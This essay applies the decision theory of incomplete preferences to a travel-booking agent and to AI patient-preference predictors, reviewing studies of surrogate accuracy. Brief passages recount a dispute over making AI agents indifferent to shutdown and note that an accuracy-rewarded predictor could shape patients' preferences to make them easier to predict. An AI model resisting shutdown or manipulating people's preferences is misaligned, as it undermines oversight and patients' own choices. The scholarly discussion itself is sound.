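Someone who has to choose between incommensurable options may choose differently on different days, and the program will wrongly treat this as error. Benavoli and colleagues therefore allow her to leave options unranked. The program's payoff becomes a vector with one number for each of her utilities, and the program compares vectors only by dominance. They prove that if she makes no mistakes, no other action dominates deferring to her, whether or not the program is uncertain.

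This guarantee does not rule out acting without asking. Suppose the agent has already booked Lisbon, with payoffs of 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, and is considering a switch to Barcelona, with 5 and 8. The game assumes that the principal keeps the status quo unless the new option is better, so deferring leads to Lisbon. Neither deferring nor switching without asking dominates the other. Deferring was the best action for an uncertain agent with a reliable principal when there was a single utility, but with vectors both actions are merely acceptable. Benavoli and colleagues say that the agent takes no action when its options are incomparable, but this is an additional rule that does not follow from the payoffs.

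The case for asking gets weaker if asking lowers utility. Benavoli and colleagues analyse this for a single utility and find that an agent with no uncertainty never asks. The same reasoning extends to vectors of utilities. If the agent knows both of the traveller's utilities, and a message lowers each of them slightly, asking yields a little less than 8 and a little less than 5. Keeping Lisbon without asking yields 8 and 5, so it dominates asking. In this game, asking is worthwhile only if it might reveal something about utilities the traveller already has. Chang wants the machine to ask so that a person can settle what her values have so far left open, but the payoffs don't include that benefit. A designer who shares Chang's view would have to add it to the payoffs or require the agent to ask regardless of them.

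## Formal theory: how an agent can choose when preferences have gaps

If the traveller has told the booking agent not to ask her, the agent needs a rule for choosing between options that her preferences don't rank. The simplest is the maximality rule, which lets the agent choose any option as long as she doesn't prefer another available option to it. For a client with complete preferences, this means choosing the best option or one of those tied for best.

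The rule is slightly too permissive even for a single choice. In *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, Bales (2017) describes a compromise that is two cents better than a rival on one ranking and about fifty dollars worse on the other. As with the Valencia trip, maximality permits the compromise and E-admissibility excludes it. But E-admissibility can also permit a mistake. If one permitted weighting ignored price, full-price and discounted Barcelona would tie for first on that weighting, and the agent could pay the full price. An agent that applies both rules avoids both mistakes. Bales also considers taking the option with the highest total value across all rankings. With cost weights of 0.4 and 0.6, this would weight cost and architecture equally, so twenty euros would again decide the traveller's choice.

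### A loss in two swaps

Suppose the agent holds the discounted Lisbon trip, and a travel site offers to exchange it for Barcelona at no charge. The traveller has no preference between them, so the maximality rule permits the swap. The next day the site offers to exchange Barcelona for Lisbon at full price. Again she has no preference, so the rule permits the swap. She now has the trip she started with, but it costs her twenty euros more.

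Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, explain how a trader could repeat this. She prefers the discounted trip to the full-price one, so the agent would pay a small fee, say five euros, to get the discount back. The site can then offer Barcelona again. After four rounds, the fees add up to the whole value of the discount. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Her preferences need not be inconsistent for this to happen. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019), citing the economist Michael Mandler, notes that a consumer whose preferences are transitive but incomplete may choose in cycles when she is forced to choose.

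Some decision theorists take money pumps to show that rational preferences must be complete. One reply is that the traveller's preferences never *require* a swap across the gap. Sami Petersen draws this distinction in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calling a money pump "forcing" only if an agent's preferences compel it to accept a sure loss. He proves that an agent that knows the outcome of each option can avoid forcing pumps even without foresight, provided that its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The traveller's preferences meet this condition.

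That is little reassurance to a client, because an agent that is allowed to lose her money will sometimes do so. If the agent tosses a coin to decide on each swap the rule permits, she has a one in four chance of ending up with full-price Lisbon and paying twenty euros for nothing.

### Staying put, remembering and planning

The agent could refuse to swap options that the traveller's preferences don't rank. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a similar condition, economist Truman Bewley's inertia, under which a person leaves the default option only for one she prefers. An inert agent would keep the discounted Lisbon trip and lose nothing. But inertia can cost the traveller money. If an inert agent holds the full-price Lisbon trip, and the site will exchange it for Barcelona and then Barcelona for the discounted Lisbon trip, the agent rejects the first exchange and never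 gets the discount.

Another reply is that the agent should remember what it gave up and refuse anything worse than that. If it exchanged a discounted trip to Lisbon for one to Barcelona, it may keep Barcelona, but it may not switch back to Lisbon at full price. Its choices then depend on its history, since an agent that had never held the discounted trip could still choose full-price Lisbon over Barcelona.

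The same problem can arise without any swaps. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* discusses a puzzle by Brian Hedden about a scuba holiday and a safari, which can be adapted to the traveller. On Monday, the agent holds free reservations for both cities and must attach a twenty-euro voucher to one of them. On Tuesday, it must confirm one reservation and drop the other. The agent attaches the voucher to Lisbon. On Tuesday, the traveller has no preference between Lisbon with the voucher and Barcelona without it, so the agent confirms Barcelona. Each step was permissible, but she could have had Barcelona for twenty euros less.

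Adam Elga objects to using earlier plans to solve such puzzles. On Tuesday the agent faces the same two trips, with the same consequences, as an agent who meets them for the first time, so Elga sees no reason why Monday's decision should make it irrational to choose one of them. Bradley replies that preferences don't settle everything about how to choose. When they leave several options open, a person still has to pick, and some ways of picking are better than others. Picking in line with earlier picks is a weak tie-breaker that makes sense as a general policy, just as regular exercise does even if a single session makes little difference. Bradley calls this honouring a "commitment", by which he means something that comes automatically with a choice, whereas Chang means a separate act of will.

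Elga's objection has some force for a person choosing for herself, who might not mind wasting the voucher, but much less for an agent that has to account for its work to someone else. This is because the traveller will judge Monday's and Tuesday's decisions together, and they cost her twenty euros in total.

Petersen turns memory and planning into a formal rule called dynamic strong maximality. At every step, the agent considers the complete plans still open to it and keeps those that its preferences allow. It then drops any of these plans that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. An agent that foresees both of the site's offers will therefore never go from discounted Lisbon through Barcelona to full-price Lisbon, though it may still end up in either city. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could have foreseen.

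The proof assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same over time and contain no circle of the kind described above. It also assumes that the agent knows the structure of the choices ahead and assigns definite probabilities to chance events. If the agent chooses its favourite plan afresh at each step, the proof also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards from its last choice doesn't need that condition. The proof is easiest for an agent that always sticks to its original plan, since it never carries out a plan that looked worse at the start.

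Unforeseen offers are harder to handle. If the agent keeps a full-price Lisbon booking and later learns that it could have exchanged a Barcelona booking for a discounted Lisbon one, it has missed a gain. Petersen points out that complete preferences would not have helped, because an agent acting for someone indifferent between the cities could have made the same mistake.

Memory might also gradually fill in the gaps, since each pick rules out some later ones. Petersen calls this "trammelling". He shows that it does not happen if no new options turn up. When they do, an agent with transitive preferences can still pick freely among unbeaten options that it cannot rank against one another. He also gives a lower limit on how many such options will remain, but it assumes that an agent that can rank A against B and B against C can also rank A against C. The traveller's preferences do not fit this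 assumption. She ranks a free Lisbon trip above both Barcelona and full-price Lisbon, but she cannot rank those two against each other. Her gap may well survive many bookings, but Petersen's limit does not guarantee that it will.

### Closing the gaps in advance

Petersen was responding to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences does better if it closes them by committing itself in advance. They picture the agent as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and can veto any swap. For the traveller, one member could give cost a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4. The thriftier member vetoes swapping full-price Lisbon for Barcelona, and the member who cares more about architecture vetoes swapping Barcelona for discounted Lisbon. Both prefer discounted Lisbon to full-price Lisbon, so both could gain by agreeing to give up these vetoes.

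The bargain can improve the outcome even if the agent never gets one offer after the other. Suppose that in 50 of 100 cases the agent holds full-price Lisbon and is offered Barcelona, and in the other 50 it holds Barcelona and is offered discounted Lisbon. With the vetoes in force, it ends up with full-price Lisbon 50 times and Barcelona 50 times. Under the bargain, it ends up with Barcelona 50 times and discounted Lisbon 50 times. The number of trips to each city is the same, but the Lisbon trips are all discounted.

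If the split is 40 to 60, the committee can randomise, accepting all 40 exchanges for Barcelona and two-thirds of the 60 exchanges away from it. This again leaves the number of Barcelona trips unchanged. An agent that always accepts such exchanges behaves as if the traveller ranked discounted Lisbon above Barcelona and Barcelona above full-price Lisbon. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps are unstable, because an agent with gaps has a reason to remove them.

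Their argument works against an inert agent, which vetoes every swap across a gap. An agent that plans ahead already gets the gain from offers it can foresee, without closing any gaps. The bargain keeps an advantage only when the agent doesn't know which offers are coming. In half the cases the agent then gets Barcelona in place of full-price Lisbon, and in the other half it gets discounted Lisbon in place of Barcelona. The traveller has no preference within either pair. The bargain improves her odds, because a half chance of full-price Lisbon becomes a half chance of discounted Lisbon, but it never gives her a trip that she prefers to the one she would otherwise have had.

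In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that Petersen's agent only moves the problem to the start, because it picks a plan and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that the pick doesn't reveal a preference, because an agent that took Barcelona from a menu of all three trips might take discounted Lisbon from the same menu next time.

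The dispute began with an AI safety proposal by Elliott Thornley to build agents that have no preference about when people shut them down. A later version, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025), proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Wentworth worries about what such an agent would actually do about its off switch, so the fact that another plan was permissible at the start does little to reassure him. Petersen agrees that permissibility alone does not make an agent safe to shut down, and relies on Thornley's further conditions for that. A holiday is different, because the traveller can take only one that week and wants the agent to settle on a plan.

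### From the agent's preferences to the traveller's

Both arguments are about an agent's own preferences, but the booking agent acts on someone else's. Petersen's result carries over fairly well, because the proof compares plans by a set of preferences and works the same way whoever holds them. However, it protects the traveller only relative to the preferences the agent attributes to her. If the agent is wrong about them, it will avoid losses she does not mind and accept some that she does. If she commits to Barcelona halfway through, her preferences have changed and the proof no longer applies, so the agent should follow her new preferences and ignore its earlier plan. The proof also doesn't cover choices the agent doesn't know about. For example, she may phone the site herself and give up a discount the agent has never heard of.

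Wentworth and Lorell's argument carries over less well. The members of the traveller's committee are two weightings in a model of one woman, and she has not agreed to any bargain between them. Such a bargain could be a sensible policy for handling swaps, and she could authorise it, but the agent should not conclude from it that she now prefers Barcelona to full-price Lisbon.

The argument looks even weaker when a company applies it to many clients. Suppose 50 clients hold full-price Lisbon trips and 50 hold Barcelona trips, and all of them have the traveller's preferences. The company moves the first 50 to Barcelona and the others to discounted Lisbon. It can truthfully report that none of its clients is paying full price for Lisbon any more, but no client prefers her new trip to her old one.

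### Two sealed envelopes

The philosopher Caspar Hare devised a case to isolate the question of whether better odds can be worth having if they never lead to a preferred outcome. In the traveller's version, a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes, one white and one brown, holds the Lisbon trip and which holds the Barcelona trip. Somebody then adds ten euros to the white envelope, and the agent must take one envelope.

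| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| White envelope | Lisbon and 10 euros | Barcelona and 10 euros |
| Brown envelope | Barcelona | Lisbon |

Hare thinks the agent has to take the white envelope, because the ten euros count in its favour and the agent knows of nothing that favours the brown one. He also compares the case with one where the agent can take a single envelope, equally likely to hold either city, with or without ten euros. There it should obviously take the money. The chances of each outcome are the same in both cases, so if only the outcomes and their chances matter, the agent should take the money in both.

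Hare's theory, prospectism, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on some way of completing the person's preferences. In the traveller's scores, ten euros are worth a quarter of a point for cost. The white envelope's expected total is 6.6 with a cost weight of 0.4 and 6.65 with a weight of 0.6. The brown envelope's is 6.5 with either weight, so prospectism requires the agent to take the white one.

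The opposing argument is based on what the envelopes contain. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between Lisbon with ten euros and Barcelona without. If it landed tails, the choice is between Barcelona with ten euros and Lisbon without. The traveller has no preference in either case, so the agent knows that she would not prefer the white envelope if she could see the contents. According to this argument, the agent shouldn't have to take that envelope just because it can't see them.

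Bales and colleagues accept this argument. They propose a principle, Competitiveness, that permits an action if, in every possible state of the world, its result is not worse than any alternative's. Taking either envelope meets this condition, so the agent may take either. In the single-envelope case, refusing the money gives a worse result whichever city the envelope holds, so the agent must take the money.

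They also reject Hare's way of counting considerations, using the example of a man whose house has burnt down. A charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left-hand box. The charity then adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to each box. The man badly wants both a suit and casual clothes, and only the left-hand box can give him both. But if he lists his chances of getting each item separately, the boxes differ only by the dollar, which wrongly favours the right-hand box. So considerations don't always add up item by item. The example is convincing for goods whose value depends on what they are combined with, such as a suit and casual clothes, but ten euros are worth about the same to the traveller in Lisbon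 as in Barcelona.

Another objection is that prospectism is too sensitive to the odds. If a die roll puts Lisbon in the white envelope only on a six, prospectism permits taking either envelope, yet in the single-envelope case the agent should take the money whatever the odds. Bales and colleagues find this mismatch suspicious. Hare can naturally reply that, with the die, the white envelope probably holds Barcelona and the brown one Lisbon, so the traveller's preference gap between the cities affects the choice again.

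*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) gives the newest argument for the white envelope. It adds a third option that is worse than both trips in every respect, such as a weekend in an ugly and very expensive airport hotel. If a coin toss will send the traveller to either Lisbon or the hotel, she surely doesn't care whether heads means Lisbon or the hotel. The same is true of a toss between Barcelona and the hotel. The argument then uses four gambles on three equally likely results.

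| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Lisbon | Barcelona | Hotel |
| Gamble 2 | Hotel | Barcelona | Lisbon |
| Gamble 3 | Barcelona | Hotel | Lisbon |
| Gamble 4 | Barcelona | Lisbon | Hotel |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping the hotel with one of the cities, so she should be indifferent between the two. This step uses the sure-thing principle, under which she should ignore any result where two gambles give the same prize. By transitivity, she should then be indifferent between gamble 1 and gamble 4. Those two give the same prize on result 3 and differ only in swapping Lisbon and Barcelona between the other results. So she shouldn't care which city a coin assigns to heads and which to tails, although she cannot rank the cities. The ten euros then make the white envelope better.

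Anyone who agrees with Bales and colleagues has to reject one of these steps, most likely the sure-thing principle. That principle is closely related to the independence axiom, and in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Lederman argues for dropping independence when preferences are incomplete. He shows that, over a rich enough range of options, independence conflicts with the principle that nobody should prefer one gamble to another unless some outcome of the first is preferable to some outcome of the second.

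Francis and Gustafsson reject that principle. They compare a job offering $160,000 and 35 days of holiday with a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages only $150,000 and 30 days. A person might reasonably prefer the definite offer to the coin toss while having no preference between that offer and either package. The example seems right to sensible people who value money and time at a steady rate, and it somewhat strengthens Hare's side of the dispute.

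The booking agent can take the white envelope before the philosophical dispute is settled, because Bales and colleagues also permit that choice. The only dispute is over whether the agent may leave the ten euros behind. It should take them, also for a commercial reason. If a seller knows that an agent is willing to leave small sums behind whenever a gap in its preferences hides the difference, the seller can arrange its offers to keep that money.

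### Records, limits and refunds

A booking agent needs a record of the options it has passed over as well as the bookings it has held. In the voucher case, it never held Barcelona with the voucher, but it could have, which is why booking Barcelona without the voucher on Tuesday is a mistake. An engineer can give the agent this memory even if it maximises a single number. As *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out, a utility function can score a whole history of situations and actions, not just the latest situation.

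The agent should use the record only to break ties. Suppose it gives up a discounted trip to Lisbon for one to Barcelona, and the airline then cancels the Barcelona flight. The only trip left is Lisbon at full price, which the traveller still prefers to staying at home. An agent that refused everything worse than what it once gave up would leave her at home. Petersen's rule would book the trip, because it uses the past only to choose among plans that her present preferences allow.

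Limits on swapping are useful when the agent can't see far ahead. A reasonable default is not to swap across a gap unless firm offers are already available that lead to something she prefers to her current booking. The agent would then go from full-price Lisbon through Barcelona to discounted Lisbon if the site guaranteed both exchanges, but it would not accept Barcelona merely in the hope of a better offer later. She would occasionally miss a lucky gain, but the agent would not repeatedly switch her booking between cities.

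If a series of permissible picks still goes badly, the traveller cannot complain about any single pick, since she authorised the agent to pick. But she did not authorise it to exchange a discounted Lisbon trip for the same trip at full price. If the agent could have prevented the loss by keeping a record or looking ahead, the company that runs it should refund the twenty euros, because the fault lies in how the agent combined its picks. If the loss came from an offer nobody could have foreseen, it is fairer for the traveller to bear it, as she would if she had booked the trip herself the day before a sale.

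## Studies of surrogates and preference predictors

Since at least the 1990s, medical researchers have tested how well one person can decide as another would. An unconscious patient can't say whether a substituted judgement was right, so researchers study patients who can still make their own decisions. They describe a hypothetical illness to a patient and ask which treatments he would want. They also ask his surrogate, usually a relative, to predict his answers without seeing them, and then count how often the predictions match.

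### How often surrogates are right

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed treatment beforehand.

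More than 90 per cent of the scenarios concerned treatment that would save or prolong the patient's life. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same authors, quotes one about a patient who has been in a coma for months after a stroke, needs a machine to breathe and will probably not wake up. The scenario asks whether he would want the doctor to try to revive him if his heart stopped.

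Agreement between surrogates and patients ranges from 33 to 100 per cent in the studies listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, with a median of 71. The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates are more accurate when they have discussed the patient's preferences. One of the listed studies, with 50 pairs, found that they were, but according to the summary in *I Wish I Knew*, such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. If so, these discussions may make relatives more confident without making them more accurate.

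A score of 68 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how varied the patients' answers were. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports that, in its first scenario, 195 of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug. Their surrogates predicted the answers with 96 per cent accuracy, but a stranger who said "yes" every time would have scored 97.5 per cent. Statisticians correct for chance agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was only 0.18 in this scenario and slightly below zero in the fourth, which offered a place in a clinical trial, even though the surrogates' raw accuracy over all four scenarios was 76.5 per cent.

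Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a rule based on opinion polls, which uses no information about the individual patient. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment only if it gives them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent in the same scenarios, so knowing the patient gave surrogates no measurable advantage. Shalowitz and colleagues think both did well because these scenarios were easier than the ones they had to leave out.

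### How often patients agree with themselves

Some of the surrogates' errors may occur because patients do not always give the same answer twice. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies that measured how stable patients' preferences were. In 17 of them, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same. Preferences to refuse treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive it.

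A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), found less stability. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients, and in ten of those studies at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if he changed even once, and used the highest figure when a study reported several. If every patient had a 15 per cent chance of changing his answer between one interview and the next, 15 per cent would count as unstable after two interviews and 48 per cent after five. In the better studies, the share of patients who had changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional interview.

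Patients often change their minds for good reasons. Murali and colleagues found that changes in preference were linked to changes in health, to mood and to how well patients understood their prognosis. Someone who refuses intensive care after learning that his cancer is incurable is not being inconsistent. But in one of their studies, the patients most likely to change where they wanted to die were those who had no clear preference at the start, which is consistent with some of them having picked an option without preferring it.

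A small study of frail older people, *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, found a similar pattern. Only 61 per cent of participants gave a stable rating of how important it was to extend their lives, compared with at least 80 per cent for each of five other aims, such as comfort and independence. Extending life also received the most "don't know" answers, though only 8 per cent of participants gave that answer.

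Instability in patients' preferences limits how accurate any predictor can be. Suppose a patient would accept a treatment on 80 per cent of days and refuse it on the others, at random. If researchers ask him on two different days, his answers will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A surrogate who always predicts "yes" will be right 80 per cent of the time, and nobody can do better without some way of telling which days he would refuse. With patients like this, a surrogate who scored 68 per cent would be only 12 percentage points below the best possible score. If a patient is equally likely to say yes or no, even the best predictor will be right only half the time.

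### Two kinds of predictor

If a rule based on polls can predict a patient's wishes as well as a relative can, a program with better data might do better. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a Patient Preference Predictor to two papers that Annette Rid and David Wendler published in 2014. Researchers would survey a large number of people about hypothetical treatments and record facts such as age, sex and religion. When a patient could no longer decide, the program would use his circumstances and characteristics to estimate how likely he was to want each treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues had imagined a doctor entering "pneumonia" and "severe Alzheimer's disease" for an elderly, well-educated Native American man, and learning that 90 per cent of similar people would refuse antibiotics.

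Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed fine-tuning a large language model on a patient's own data, such as his emails, earlier treatment decisions, medical records and answers to questionnaires. A doctor or relative would describe the situation, and the model would predict what he would want. It could also give a reason, for instance that he once wrote to a friend that he never wanted to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. Earp and colleagues want surrogates and doctors to treat the prediction as one piece of evidence and remain responsible for the decision. Ideally, the patient would have agreed beforehand to the use of each kind of data.

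Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working predictor that uses machine learning, with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its average accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, which its developers considered as good as or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. The surrogates in those estimates had answered different questions about different people, so the comparison does not show that the program would predict a patient's preferences better than the patient's own surrogate. Earp and colleagues call the program "P4-like", after P4, their name for the personalised version. Its developers call it a Patient Preference Predictor, which seems more accurate because it was built from a population survey. Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own design.

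Researchers have also tested general-purpose language models on simulated patients. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tests GPT-4 on 50 synthetic cancer patients, each with simulated answers to 48 questions about pairs of treatments. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* uses 605 synthetic kidney patients and tests whether GPT-4 can predict one of each patient's six choices from some of the others. The statistical model that generates these kidney patients gives each one a definite rate of exchange between, for example, waiting time and years of good kidney function. None of them can have a preferential gap, so the test cannot show how GPT-4 would treat a patient who had one.

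### Whose data, and what kind

Critics of the population-based predictor say it uses the wrong kind of data. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares using it to sentencing an offender partly by how often people of the same race reoffend. Even if the correlation is real, it has nothing to do with the offender's own reasons. A patient could object in the same way if doctors let him die because most educated men of his age would refuse treatment.

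The personalised predictor was meant to answer this complaint. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that it fails whether or not the patient left relevant writing. If Alice told a friend a month before her accident that she could imagine nothing worse than life on a machine with severe brain damage, her family can read the message themselves. They will also see when she wrote it and whether she was joking, which a trained model doesn't preserve. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will draw on its general training data and so rely on other people's preferences again. Her family would have no way to tell whether a prediction came from her own writing or from that data.

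This dilemma has a possible way out. Someone's attitude to dependence may show in hundreds of small remarks, and a model might combine them better than a tired relative could, even if no single remark would convince a reader. But nobody has shown that a model does this well for medical choices. Starke and Jox raise a similar worry. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can adjust how strongly a model reflects the patient's data rather than its original training, and that only experiments will settle how well this works.

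Marchegiani would build a search tool instead. It would find the patient's own statements, sort them into those for and those against the treatment, and show each with its date and source. Alice's family might see an email in which she rejects life on machines next to a message in which she says she doesn't want to leave her children. This exposes more of her private life than a one-line prediction would, and leaves her family with more to decide. Marchegiani thinks leaving more to the family is an advantage. That is surely true for a patient with a gap, because two lists of reasons describe her state of mind better than a single answer. The family would still need to read the lists with care, because Alice might have a gap, but she might also have changed her mind or told her parents what they wanted to hear.

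Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest avoiding the dispute by using predictors for best-interests decisions, which doctors in intensive care often make. Even someone who thinks impersonal data can't support a substituted judgement could accept the data as evidence of what is good for a patient. The researchers expect predictors to make these decisions more accurate, consistent and quick. But consistency is a doubtful benefit when patients' interests don't settle the choice between two treatments. The program might then give all these patients the more common treatment, just as a booking agent might send all its undecided clients to the cheaper city.

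### Whether a model can be relied on

Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, doubts that language models are suited to predicting patients' preferences. Developers train them to predict the next piece of a text. He points out that climate models also make predictions, but nobody expects one to predict medical preferences if it gets enough data. A language model's answers also depend on features of a question that ought not to matter, such as politeness or punctuation, so two doctors who asked about the same patient in different words might get opposite answers.

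Earp and colleagues concede much of this, but reply that people's judgements also depend on how a question is phrased, that developers can test prompts systematically, and that the fair comparison is with actual surrogates, who are often wrong. These are reasonable grounds for building and testing a prototype, but they would be weak grounds for using one, because relatives can at least say they are unsure, while an unstable model may answer with the same confidence each time. A useful test would ask the model the same question about the same patient in twenty different wordings and report how often the answer changed.

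Sharadin objects on moral grounds that a program rewarded only for accuracy can succeed either by learning what people prefer or by influencing them so that their preferences become easier to predict. It can't influence a patient in a coma. But Ballantyne and Style suggest using the predictor earlier, to fill in a draft advance directive (written instructions for future care) that a competent patient can correct, and Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion. If the patient has a gap in her preferences between two treatments, she may well accept whichever one the draft contains. The prediction would then count as correct, even though the program had supplied the answer.

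### Prediction and consent

Better predictions help to establish what the patient would have decided, but even a perfectly accurate prediction is not a decision by the patient. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that saying others ought to act on the prediction is a separate moral claim.

According to Marchegiani, the ethicist Marco Annoni argues that respecting a patient's autonomy requires some act by which the patient directly expressed a preference, so an inclination that a model detects in old emails doesn't qualify. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* similarly distinguishes probable reconstructions from preferences that patients have formed deliberately and authorised for later use. Earp and colleagues reply that their predictor draws on the patient's own words and behaviour, and so stays connected to the values she really had.

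That reply works best for a patient who had a settled preference but never signed a form. If she plainly did not want to live on a machine, it would be perverse to ignore this just because she said so in an email. The reply works much less well for a patient whose values leave a gap between the treatments, because her emails may express all those values accurately and still not favour either one. She never performed the act of choosing, so Annoni's objection applies fully, whether or not Chang is right that such an act creates new reasons.

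Some critics therefore think hospitals should spend the money on getting people to write advance directives. Sharadin would make having one a condition of non-urgent, publicly subsidised care. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns have achieved little, and cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead influences treatment at the end of life. A directive is better evidence of consent than a prediction, but a compulsory form with only "yes" and "no" boxes would also collect some answers that people merely picked. A third box, where they could name someone to choose for them, would serve these people better.

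### Digital twins

Earp and colleagues also take encouragement from a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and others, who built simulations of 1,052 real people, which some researchers call "digital twins". An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. A language model then answered, in the role of that participant, questions from the General Social Survey, an American questionnaire on social attitudes. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then answered them again two weeks later.

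Park and colleagues calculated the twins' headline score of about 85 per cent by dividing their raw accuracy by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for instance, a twin that matched 68 per cent of them would score 85 per cent. Earp and colleagues describe the method correctly, but then say that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates achieve. This compares the twins' adjusted score with the surrogates' raw rate of 68 per cent. If patients also repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the surrogates would score 85 per cent on Park's scale too.

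Marchegiani adds that the study did not test the method Earp and colleagues proposed. The model was given the whole interview when it answered, whereas the personalised predictor would be trained further on years of emails. Marchegiani thinks the predictor would almost certainly be less accurate. This may be too confident, since the emails could contain things that a two-hour interview missed, but nothing in the study suggests that the predictor would be more accurate. The study's questions were also about opinions, not treatments, and a person may have firm views on government spending but none on ventilators.

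Dividing by the repeat rate is a sensible way to avoid counting a participant's inconsistency as the twin's error, but the resulting score can exceed 100 per cent. The patient who says yes on 80 per cent of days repeats his own answer 68 per cent of the time. A twin that always says yes for him would match his answer 80 per cent of the time and score about 118 per cent.

### What a correct prediction matches

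These studies all score predictions against the answer a person gave on a particular day. A man with advanced cancer might be offered chemotherapy, which would bring some extra months of life and a good deal of nausea, or comfort care at home. He understands both options and has a preferential gap between them, meaning that he prefers neither and still wouldn't if chemotherapy gave him two more weeks of life. When a questionnaire asks whether he would want chemotherapy, he ticks "yes" only because he has to answer. If his daughter predicts "yes", the researchers record a success, but she would have understood him just as well if she had predicted "no", because his answer didn't reflect a preference.

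Suppose that 60 of 100 patients have a firm preference and always give the same answer, while the other 40 have a gap and pick at random. The best possible predictor gets all 60 firm patients right and about half of the others, so it scores 80 per cent. A quarter of its correct predictions match random picks. A second predictor identifies all 40 gaps and reports "no preference" for those patients. It describes the patients more accurately but scores only 60 per cent, because "no preference" is never counted as a correct answer. Park's correction doesn't help. These patients repeat 80 per cent of their answers, so the correction would raise the first predictor's score to 100 per cent and the second's only to 75. Training a program to maximise this score would teach it to guess when it ought to hand the choice back.

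Nobody knows how many real patients are like those 40. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* reports that, in four studies, between 12 and 42 per cent of patients did not prefer any specific life-sustaining treatment or had not yet formed a preference. The review attributes this to nobody having explicitly discussed the alternatives with them. Many might have formed a preference after a proper conversation, so these figures don't measure how common gaps are. Accuracy also varies with a study's format, and was higher in extreme scenarios and under forced choice, according to a review cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Most people probably agree in extreme scenarios, and forced choice removes the answer that a person with a gap would want to give.

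Gaps are probably most common in the cases where people want predictors. Earp and colleagues explain that if one treatment were clearly best, doctors could simply give it. Predictors matter when the patient has to weigh a longer life against a better one. Using a predictor in such a case assumes that the patient would have weighed the two and reached a result. Some patients would have, but a trade-off between two large and very different goods is the standard example of a hard choice.

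Earp and colleagues come close to this problem when they discuss a question from the philosopher Ben Schwan, who asked whether the predictor should aim at the choice a patient would make or the choice that best fits her values. They favor the choice that best fits her values. For example, a patient with a morbid fear of needles might refuse a drip, but the predictor should disregard the fear and go by what she cares about. This is a sensible aim, but the test they recommend compares predictions with what competent people *say* they would choose, so a prediction that correctly disregarded the fear would be scored as wrong. And if her values permit either of two treatments, the program should report both, but neither the test nor the proposed output allows for that.

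Researchers could improve the tests without much extra work by letting patients answer "no preference", using the small improvement test to distinguish preference gaps from indifference, and asking surrogates and programs to predict the result. A program that only reports a 50 per cent chance of "yes" would not pass, because it can also give that figure when it lacks information.

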